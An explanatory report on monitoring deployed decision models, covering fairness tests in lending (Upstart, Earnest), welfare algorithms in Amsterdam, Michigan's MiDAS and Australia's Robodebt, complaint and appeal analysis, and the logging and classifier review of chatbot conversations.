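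A hospital shouldn't withhold antibiotics from patients with suspected sepsis to find out whether a model predicted their risk correctly, because delay can kill them. A benefits office shouldn't withhold a payment from someone who is entitled to it either. Withholding sepsis alerts from doctors is less drastic, since they can still treat the patient, but it becomes hard to defend once there is good evidence that the alerts save lives. The hospital can then still compare treated and untreated patients with similar predictions, but it has to rely on assumptions about why doctors treated some and not others.

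## How are unequal effects on different groups found?

The invented lender's total approvals hardly changed when it wrongly refused 60 people a month from a group of 600. To find this kind of harm, the lender has to choose a measure and compare it across groups.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is each group's approval rate. The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate divided by a comparison group's. In the example, 50% of the smaller group and 60% of everyone else got loans, so the ratio was 0.83. A common rule of thumb, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission developed for hiring, treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a warning sign. By that rule, the 60 refusals would not have been a concern.

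Lenders often compare groups' interest rates using the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation of rates across all applicants. If one group pays 19.2% on average, another pays 18% and the standard deviation is 6 points, the result is 0.2. Many lenders would consider that small, although the higher rate costs a borrower roughly $110 more in the first year of a five-year, $10,000 loan.

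Gaps between groups in approvals and in prices are connected. Upstart's system calculates an interest rate for each loan applicant and declines anyone whose rate is above the maximum its partner lenders allow. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), by the US civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, points out that a lender with a low maximum may show a larger gap in approvals, while one with a high maximum may show a larger gap in prices.

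The other two measures use outcomes. A lender can compare error rates, such as the share of people in each group who would have repaid but didn't get a loan. It can also check calibration separately for each group.

These measures can give different results even when the model's predictions are correct. Suppose the model puts every applicant in one of two bands, with default risks of 5% and 20%, and these risks are accurate for both groups. The lender approves only the safer band, which contains 600 of every 1,000 applicants from the larger group but only 500 of every 1,000 from the smaller group.

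| | Larger group | Smaller group, same rule | Smaller group, 100 more approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Defaults among borrowers | 5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Refused, among those who would have repaid | 36% | 46% | 37% |

With the same rule for everyone, calibration is perfect and borrowers in both groups default equally often, but approvals and errors are unequal. Approving 100 more people from the smaller group almost removes those two gaps, but its borrowers then default more often. (US law generally forbids a separate cut-off by race, so a lender would have to change the model for everyone.)

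Other numbers can produce the same conflict. In its first report on Upstart, Relman Colfax cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three common definitions of fairness can all hold only in narrow circumstances, such as when the groups have equal default rates. The lender also can't calculate the last row of the table without some way to learn about the people it refused.

### Estimating race from a name and address

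US mortgage lenders collect data on applicants' race, but other lenders usually don't have it and often may not ask. Many estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. This method starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where she lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

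Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in her neighbourhood. The probability that she is Black is (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%. If she lived in a neighbourhood where the ratio was reversed, the probability would be 20%.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to neighbourhood, and that loan applicants are typical of the people who live around them. A person's estimate may also change a lot if they take a spouse's surname.

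A lender can use the probabilities in two ways, both of which can give a wrong estimate of the gap between groups. Relman Colfax used proportional weighting, in which an applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counts as half a person in each group. The alternative is to assign people to a group only if their probability of belonging to it reaches a cut-off, such as 80%.

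Suppose 1,000 applicants each have an 80% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being white, and another 1,000 have the reverse. The probabilities are accurate, and the two sets of applicants live in different neighbourhoods.

| What approval depends on | True gap | Proportional weighting | 80% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: 50% of Black and 60% of white applicants | 10 points | 3.6 points | 6 points |
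| Neighbourhood: 50% in one and 60% in the other | 6 points | 6 points | 10 points |

In the first row, proportional weighting mixes some white applicants' results into the Black figure and some Black applicants' results into the white figure. The approval ratio appears to be 0.94 instead of 0.83, and the lender needs about 2.8 times as many applications to detect the gap. In the second row, proportional weighting is accurate, but the cut-off exaggerates the gap because it assigns everyone in a neighbourhood the same race. The lender can't tell from the estimates alone which situation it is in.

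BISG is too unreliable to use for some groups, so Relman Colfax left out American Indian, Alaskan Native and multiracial applicants. The firm estimated sex from first names and took age from dates of birth.

### How long it takes with 600 applicants

Even if the lender knows who belongs to each group, a small group provides little data. Suppose the smaller group's approval rate falls to 57%, while the other 9,400 applicants still have a rate of 60%. The standard error of one month's gap is:

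√(0.57 × 0.43 / 600 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 9,400) = about 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

A test at the 5% level has only about a 30% chance of detecting a 3-point gap in one month. For an 80% chance, the lender needs about four months of data, and by then it has approved about 72 fewer people from the group than it would have at the old rate. Even a million applications from other people would only cut the wait to about three and a half months, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the group's 600 monthly applications.

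The ratio in this example is 0.95, so the four-fifths rule would not raise an alarm unless the group's approval rate fell below 48%. A fixed threshold can also raise false alarms in very small groups. If a group sends 50 applications a month and has a true approval rate of 60%, its ratio will fall below 0.90 by chance in about one month in six.

Checking repayment by group takes much longer. If the default rate among the group's 360 monthly borrowers rises from the predicted 5% to 6%, the lender needs about eleven months of loans for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and then has to wait another year for the last outcomes. One month of loans was enough for all 6,000 borrowers.

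### Combined groups

A lender that checks race and sex separately can miss a gap that affects only women of one race.

| Approvals | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group | 198 of 300 (66%) | 162 of 300 (54%) | 60% |
| Everyone else | 2,802 of 4,700 (59.6%) | 2,838 of 4,700 (60.4%) | 60% |
| Total | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A lender can approve men and women at the same rate, and a larger and a smaller group at the same rate, yet approve women in the smaller group much less often. It will find this gap only if it checks the approval rate for women in that group specifically.

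Each division leaves fewer people to compare. To detect a 3-point gap among these 300 women, the lender would need more than seven months of data. Each division also adds comparisons. Two sexes, two age bands and six racial categories make 24 combinations, so tests at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm a month. The Bonferroni correction would prevent most of those, but the lender would then need about twice as much data to detect the same gap. It may do better to choose a few combinations in advance, based on complaints or known problems, and pool several months of data for each.

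### Approval gaps at Upstart

Upstart's case is unusual because an outside monitor tested a credit model that was in use and published its methods. The case began in February 2020, when the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more for loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020, Upstart, the advocacy group and a civil rights organisation, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as monitor.

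Before Relman Colfax began testing its model, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority racial group had the same average as other colleges. Relman Colfax tested only the changed model, so it couldn't determine whether the changes had helped.

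It looked for approval ratios below 0.90 and standardized price differences above 0.30, and counted only statistically significant gaps. It chose 0.90 over four-fifths (0.80) partly because an automated model is easier to adjust and retest than a hiring process. It didn't adjust for credit history or other legitimate criteria, because a different model might use those criteria with less effect on one group. A gap was therefore a reason to look for a better model, but did not prove illegal discrimination.

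In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants had a lower approval rate than white applicants, and women had a lower rate than men, but only the ratio of Black to white approval rates was below 0.90. Hispanic applicants, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and people aged 62 or over had higher approval rates than their comparison groups. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) found the ratio for Black applicants below 0.90 again in the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. By then, Hispanic applicants also had a lower approval rate than their comparison group, though the gap was smaller. The firm did not publish the exact ratios.

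Upstart described the approval gap as "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. After the monitoring ended, the company said its model "does not lead to pricing disparities", as the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) reports. The monitor, however, found some price gaps for Black, Hispanic and female borrowers, all below the 0.30 threshold.

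### The search for proxies

Relman Colfax also checked whether any input was a close proxy, one that helps predict repayment solely or largely because it reveals a characteristic such as race or age. It trained simple models to predict these characteristics from Upstart's inputs and compared their F1 scores with those of random guesses weighted by group size.

| Characteristic | Random guessing | Best model using Upstart's inputs |
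|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

Relman Colfax considered the improvements for race and sex too small to matter, and no single input strongly predicted either. Some inputs did reveal age, since many credit inputs measure lengths of time, so the firm retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers. These inputs still improved predictions within at least one of the groups, which showed that they were not merely proxies for age. As a precaution, the firm recommended a lower cap on inputs such as time since graduation, so that the model would treat all values above the cap alike.

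This is reasonable evidence that the model had no obvious proxy for race, but the tests couldn't detect combinations of inputs that the model forms internally. Also, the race labels were BISG estimates, which made race harder to predict accurately.

Approval rates can differ widely between racial groups even when none of the model's inputs is a close proxy for race. Existing debt, for example, may predict default equally well among Black and white borrowers. If Black applicants have more debt on average, the model will approve a smaller share of them.

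### The dispute over a less discriminatory model

Under the legal test Relman Colfax applied, a lender with such a gap should look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that meets the same business need with a smaller gap. The firm searched for one by trying many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs and training settings. It then had to decide how much less accurate an alternative could be.

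Upstart measured accuracy with a confidential score that covered both defaults and early repayments, where lower was better. The company divided past loans into parts, tested the model on each part after training it on the others, and averaged the scores. Relman Colfax found that with five parts the average had a standard error of 10 points, so it decided to accept an alternative whose score was up to 10 points worse. It focused on two candidates.

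| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher than before | At least 0.90 |
| Ability to identify defaulters | About the same | Worse |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Relman Colfax preferred Model 2. It gave the profit estimates less weight because they assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which counts against any alternative that approves people the existing model would refuse. When Relman Colfax checked loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models had predicted too many defaults. The profit estimates still matter because Upstart depends on outside investors to fund its loans.

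Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so Relman Colfax could no longer recommend Model 2 and instead recommended that Upstart use the same method on future models. By the final report (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but it rejected the standard for acceptable accuracy.

Upstart wanted to compare each alternative directly with the existing model on the same loans. It argued that the monitor's approach was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably inaccurate, and that lenders and investors were highly sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax, the monitor, replied that a difference can be statistically reliable and still too small to matter. The existing model had been optimized for this measure of accuracy, so an alternative would often do slightly worse. If Upstart required equal accuracy,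 it would rarely adopt an alternative, and the tests could become "window-dressing".

Suppose, for example, that the existing model scores 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five samples, and the alternative scores about 5 points lower on each. That gap is smaller than the standard error of the existing model's average, which is about 7 points, so the alternative passes the monitor's test even though a direct comparison shows that it is worse on every sample.

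Upstart's method is better for detecting a difference, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. The monitor's method isn't good for deciding that either, because its tolerance depends on how precisely someone has measured the existing model. Relman Colfax calculated that using 15 results instead of five would reduce the tolerance from 10 points to about 5. An alternative that was 8 points worse would then become unacceptable, although its effect on investors would be the same. A limit based on extra defaults or lost profit would address the disagreement more directly.

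Relman Colfax had some evidence that small differences in accuracy between models might disappear in use. It trained a simplified model and a less discriminatory version on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory version was 8.9 points less accurate on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points less accurate on loans from early 2019. The test was not fully independent, because the firm had chosen that version's inputs using data up to 2021.

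Upstart said its own approach could also reduce gaps substantially, but Relman Colfax did not verify this. The company planned to use a newer technique, in which a second model looks for disparities and helps reduce them, mainly when an approval ratio fell below 0.80. It cited the cost of running it more often. Upstart also proposed a programme with lower interest rates for applicants from disadvantaged areas, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups decided they weren't in a position to endorse it.

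### Missing tests at Earnest

Earnest, a US student-loan company, was accused of not testing its models for unequal effects at all. It denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement announced on 10 July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

Until September 2017, one lender's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college. An applicant who had never missed a payment could get a lower score because other people from her college had defaulted. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points, which affected their approval rates and loan terms. The document doesn't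 include the size of the gap.

The office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly to replicate earlier lending decisions, which could have carried forward any bias in them. Until June 2023, the company automatically refused anyone who lacked at least a green card, without assessing whether they could repay.

Earnest could have looked for these gaps within months by comparing approval rates and prices, which requires no repayment data. The settlement came almost eight years after Earnest stopped using the default-rate input.

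Earnest must now test its lending models and automatic refusal rules every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must record each model's data, settings, dates of use and test results, and keep records of individual decisions for four years. It may not use the college default rate or college rankings. An internal team must oversee the testing and respond to staff concerns about bias, and the company must report to the Attorney General after an initial review and then annually for three years.

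Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disparate Impact Lives*, a law firm's analysis of the settlement, that lenders had already moved away from using college default rates. They see the case as a sign that states will continue to act against unequal effects while the federal government pulls back.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its model but still found unequal treatment after it went live. The city built Smart Check to help decide which welfare applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud. The model used 15 pieces of data, including income, assets, housing and earlier benefits. An enforcement officer checked each application the model flagged, another investigated if necessary, and a third employee made the final decision, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. An applicant could therefore go through an unnecessary investigation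 even if she eventually got her benefit.

When a model flags benefit applications for possible errors, it is important to compare how often it flags entitled applicants in each group, because a difference in total flags could reflect a real difference in how many applications contain errors.

The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) describes how the first version of the city's welfare model showed bias in testing and the city revised it. *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a Digital Speaker newsletter article, reports that the model had unfairly targeted migrants and men, and that the city reweighted its training data to correct this. Reweighting can, for example, compensate for cases where staff investigated one group too often. The city concluded that the revised model treated groups more equally than its staff did on almost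 all sensitive characteristics.

The city then tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023. The newsletter reports that the bias had shifted to Dutch nationals and women. The Rainforest Journalism Fund also mentions bias against women in the pilot, but describes it as bias that remained after the revision. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city found that the system was still not "fair and effective" and abandoned it.

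A correction based on past cases can overshoot if new applicants are different. Suppose that in the test data, a model wrongly flags 30% of migrants who are entitled to benefits and 20% of Dutch nationals who are. A correction that lowers the first rate by 5 points and raises the second by 5 makes both 25%. If the rates among new applicants would have been 26% and 24% without the correction, it changes them to 21% and 29%, leaving the rate for Dutch nationals 8 points higher. This example shows why a city would need to repeat the comparison on live cases, though it may not be what happened in Amsterdam.

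Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

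## What do complaints, appeals and staff corrections reveal?

Group comparisons find only the differences an organisation thinks to look for. People who are affected by the decisions or work with them can notice other problems because they know things the organisation doesn't. An applicant can see that a lender has recorded her annual income as her monthly income, and a caseworker may notice that the model keeps flagging people who have just changed jobs.

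| Channel | What to measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 decisions, by cause | People who don't know that anything went wrong |
| Appeals | Share of decisions appealed, and share of appeals that succeed | People who don't appeal |
| Overrides | How often staff depart from the model, in which direction and why | Errors that staff accept |
| Random case review | Errors in a random sample of decisions | Rare errors, and facts missing from the file |
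| Front-line staff and advice groups | Repeated accounts of the same problem | People who never contact them |

A complaint such as "you refused me and I don't know why" is hard to use by itself. To connect it to a cause, the lender needs to record:

- the decision's reference number and date
- the version of the model and the cut-off in use
- the inputs exactly as the model received them, and the score
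- any change that staff made to the recommendation, and their reason
- when and how the lender told the applicant, and whether the message arrived
- what the applicant disputes, what a reviewer found and whether the decision changed

The lender can then compare complaint rates between model versions, or find everyone affected by the same fault. Such records would have let a lender identify the applicants it assessed with Equifax scores during the weeks of the fault in March and April 2022.

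Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that reports should concern one specific system, so that together they provide evidence of how it behaves. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, which allow little more than rough counts. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting scheme in mainstream use for AI that meets their criteria.

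### What appeals can measure

Suppose that 80 of the invented lender's 4,000 refused applicants appeal in a month, and 60 win. A refusal counts as wrong here if a reviewer finds a factual or procedural mistake that changes the decision. (A reviewer can't tell from the file whether the model overestimates risk in general, which only repayment records can show.)

People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the 75% success rate is not the model's error rate. If the reviewers judged every appeal correctly, at least 60 of the 4,000 refusals were wrong, or 1.5%. The 3,920 refusals that nobody appealed could all be right or all be wrong, so these figures alone allow an error rate anywhere from 1.5% to 99.5%.

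A random review narrows this range. Suppose staff check 200 of the 3,920 refusals that nobody appealed and find 10 mistakes, or 5%. The estimated total is:

60 + 3,920 × 10/200 = 256 wrong refusals, or 6.4% of 4,000

The 95% interval is roughly 4% to 10%. On this estimate, appeals found fewer than a quarter of the mistakes.

Trends in appeals can mislead too. If the lender adds an appeal button to its refusal emails, 200 people might appeal the next month and 100 might win. The success rate would fall from 75% to 50% and the lender would correct 40 more mistakes, even though the model's error rate stayed the same. Chatbot ratings have a similar weakness, because users choose whether to give them.

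### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan carried out a large review of this kind, but only after the harm had occurred. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find and penalise benefit fraud. Both MiDAS and Robodebt, the Australian scheme described below, applied fixed rules rather than modern machine learning.

*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) describes how MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers reported for each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly figures, MiDAS spread the wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the eight weeks when she was out of work.

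MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't reply within 10 or 14 days, it classified her case as intentional fraud. It did the same if she denied giving false information but chose "I needed the money" as her reason for believing she was entitled to benefits. The penalty was up to four times the alleged overpayment. MiDAS also searched claims from the previous six years, so many questionnaires went to people who no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their accounts.

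In 2017, Michigan finished reviewing 62,784 unemployment fraud findings that nobody had appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases without an appeal | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
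| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

Only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals. An agency that took the absence of an appeal as a sign of a correct decision would usually have been wrong.

According to the state, most people whose fraud findings were reversed had still received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. A better-known error rate of 93%, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. It is unclear how many decisions involved no staff. The agency once estimated that only 14.8% might have been fully automatic, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

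### Who didn't appeal, and why

State law offered five stages of appeal, as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* sets out, but a claimant had to start within 30 days. *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* (Kruth, 2015) describes two men who eventually cleared their names. The agency accused George Patterson of owing $18,000. He had kept a ledger of his jobs and benefits, and he paid a lawyer $2,000 that he had set aside for taxes. David Vela missed the deadline because the agency had sent his notice to the wrong address. He learned of the accusation two years later, when he began losing a quarter of his pay each week.

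The two cases show that appealing could require a working address, old paperwork and money, which people who have lost their jobs may not have. People who appeal may therefore be better off than those who don't, and the mistakes they appeal may differ from the rest. Two cases can't show how common each obstacle was.

### Warnings about MiDAS

The number of fraud findings was a warning sign. Kruth reports that the agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. Steve Gray, who directed the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Project, noticed the rise around the time MiDAS started and was publicly calling it "robo-fraud" by July 2015.

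Objections also came from inside the agency. According to the same district court's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Stephen Geskey, who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice went "unheeded". It is unclear which director received that advice. Geskey and the head of the MiDAS project also looked into whether the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud, and concluded that it did not. The agency's director said she had been unaware of any problems.

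Several features of the process kept feedback from having much effect. A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud, and the agency lost that reluctance as a possible warning when it automated their work. When people rang the debt-collection unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency didn't transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. A judge cleared Patterson on appeal, but he then received a second fraud finding for the same period.

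In April 2015, a group of claimants sued state officials. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August, and the director testified that she did so because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. In November, the US Department of Labor formally found that the practice broke federal rules. In 2017, the state said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

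### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt made a similar averaging error with annual income. From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services took a benefit recipient's yearly earnings from tax records and divided them evenly across 26 fortnights. It then compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. The calculation would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000. Unless she could produce evidence that she hadn't, the department would demand repayment of benefits, sometimes for periods several years earlier.

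The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million.

The first warning came in 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. By the end of 2016, the public was complaining about incorrect debts, and the department paused the scheme in January 2017.

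The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined Robodebt and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law, after which the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

Appeals also exposed the problem. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled against the use of averaging, and similar decisions followed. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the department neither appealed nor changed its method. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. Individual claimants could therefore win while other people kept receiving debts calculated the same way.

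Most of the harm came after these warnings. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about 81% took place after the problems became public.

In September 2019, the government's chief legal adviser found that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. Two months later, the government said it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The scheme ended in mid-2020. In its later response, the government attributed this to a Federal Court ruling that the scheme was unlawful.

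The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for front-line staff to report problems, with managers required to review and respond to the reports. It also suggested a national phone line for advice groups and systems for alerting senior officials to important tribunal decisions. These measures would make warnings harder to overlook, but they depend on officials being willing to act.

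### Pooling individual reports

In both cases, officials could treat each complaint as a separate dispute. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that pools reports to find groups that experience harm more often than others. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all the people the system affects, and flags the group if the first is more than β times the second.

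The smaller group makes up 6% of the invented lender's applicants. If β is 2, the lender tests whether the group sends more than 12% of the complaints. The lender can check after every complaint and still keep the false alarm rate within its chosen limit, as with the continuous tests described earlier for late outcomes.

One version works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of $1 for each group. If the test always bet half the stake, a complaint from the smaller group would multiply that group's stake by 1.44, and any other complaint would multiply it by 0.94. If the group's true share of complaints is 12% or less, its stake doesn't grow on average and is unlikely ever to become large. The actual test adjusts the size of the bet as complaints arrive. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 29 groups to at most 10%, it raises an alarm when a stake reaches $290.

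A large share of complaints might only mean that a group complains more readily. Dai and colleagues handle this with a limit, b, on how many reports the group makes per harmful event, relative to the average:

group's rate of harm / average rate of harm ≥ β / b

If the smaller group sends at least twice as many complaints as its size would predict, and reports harm at most 1.25 times as readily as average, its rate of harm is at least 1.6 times the average. But how readily the group reports harm can't be measured from the complaints alone. If the group suffers twice the average harm and reports it half as readily, its share of complaints will be 6%, the same as its share of the population, and the test will miss the extra harm. This could easily happen with groups that distrust the lender or never receive its letters.

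Dai and colleagues first tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β at 2, the betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. The reports were real and in their original order, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

Their second demonstration used about 183,000 refused mortgage applications from 2019. The researchers counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income. No complaints existed, so they simulated them under three assumptions about who would complain. The table shows the average number of complaints before the betting test raised an alarm for any of 115 groups.

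| More likely to complain | β = 1.2 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthier finances | 638 | 16,425 |
| No difference: everyone refused complains | 519 | 9,977 |
| Applicants with weaker finances | 403 | 4,629 |

The groups it flagged first had average rates of harm 65% to 98% above the overall rate. A faster, approximate test was less reliable. In one setting where people with weaker finances complained more, the approximate test flagged groups whose average rate was only 5% above the overall rate.

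At 80 complaints a month, the invented lender would take about eight months to collect 638 complaints and 17 years to collect 16,425. Pooling is therefore more practical for a large lender, or for a regulator that can combine complaints about one model used by several banks. A healthy debt level doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong, so someone would still need to review individual files after an alarm.

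### When staff disagree with the model

Overrides can reveal problems that the affected person hasn't noticed. If loan officers keep approving applicants whom the model refused because their income comes from abroad, the lender has found a weakness in the model. Corrections to a model's text can be just as useful. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe a hospital that collects clinicians' notes on an AI tool that writes up appointments, along with their edits to its text. These could show, for example, that the tool often makes mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule.

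But an override can also be a mistake. Suppose loan officers approve 2.5% of refused applicants in the larger group but only 1% in the smaller one. The smaller group has 240 refusals a month, so its members would get about 29 extra loans a year instead of the 72 they would get at the larger group's rate. The lender should compare override rates between groups and between officers, and check outcomes where it can. If the approved applicants repay well, the officers may have been right to approve them.

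Few overrides may mean that the model is good, or that staff have stopped checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendations too readily. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about staff missing mistakes by models that are usually right.

Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in every 1,000 recommendations. At first, staff catch 40 of them. A year later they trust the model more and catch only 10.

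| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the model | 50 | 50 |
| Correct overrides | 40 | 10 |
| Mistakes that staff accept | 10 | 40 |
| Expected mistakes in 200 accepted cases | about 2 | about 8 |

The last row shows how a random review could reveal that the model had become worse, even though a manager who watched only the overrides might conclude that it had improved. This works only if the reviewers reach their own decisions before they see the model's.

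Human involvement offers little protection if staff have to apply the same faulty rule as the computer. Under Michigan's MiDAS system, staff sometimes decided cases themselves using the computer's logic. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, May 2017) reported on 14,454 cases in which staff had some involvement. Reviewers had reversed 47.5% of them, and in 72% of those reversals the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. In another 15% of reversals, reviewers had contacted the claimant and learned something that was not in the file.

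## How are chatbots and other language-model services monitored?

A lender can eventually compare a model's prediction with a repayment or a default, but usually nothing that happens after a chatbot replies shows whether the reply was right. Two good answers to the same question can have few words in common, and a model may answer the same question differently each time. Experts don't always agree on what a good answer is. Clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies to people in mental distress were desirable, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

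Whether a reply is harmful can also depend on earlier messages. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one test conversation, a customer with dairy items in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks the chatbot to confirm the order anyway. A friendly confirmation would look harmless to anyone who read only that reply.

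Many organisations also rent the underlying model from a supplier, who may change it. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before using them.

### From logs to human review

The organisation first logs each conversation, along with the model version, its standing instructions and any action it took, such as issuing a refund. Because there can be too many conversations to read, the organisation reviews a random sample to estimate how common problems are, and may add extra conversations on risky topics.

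A fast model called a classifier can check every conversation for one kind of content, such as talk of self-harm. A second language model, called a judge, scores some conversations against written criteria, such as whether a bank chatbot's answers agree with the bank's terms. People then review the conversations that the classifier or judge flagged, plus a random sample of the rest.

The organisation also reruns a fixed set of test questions on the live system. Because the questions stay the same, a lasting change in answer quality points to a change in the system rather than in its users. But a fixed set can easily miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that a model can give harmful answers too rarely for ordinary tests to find, yet often enough to occur in large-scale use. If one in 100,000 answers to a common question is harmful,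 asking it 100 times has a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, while a million users asking it once each would receive about ten harmful answers.

### Finding 1,000 harmful conversations in a million

Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
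| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are right, because there are so many harmless conversations to flag by mistake. Reviewing every flag for five minutes would take about 900 hours. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag at most 0.09% of harmless conversations.

A judge can shorten the queue. If it keeps 90% of the harmful conversations in the queue and 5% of the harmless ones, reviewers get about 1,310 conversations, 62% of them harmful. But the two stages together miss 190 harmful conversations, up from 100 with the classifier alone. Without a classifier, reviewers who read a random sample of 1,000 conversations would have a 37% chance of finding no harmful ones.

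### Correcting the count

The 10,890 flags greatly overstate the number of harmful conversations. If the organisation knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the estimate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

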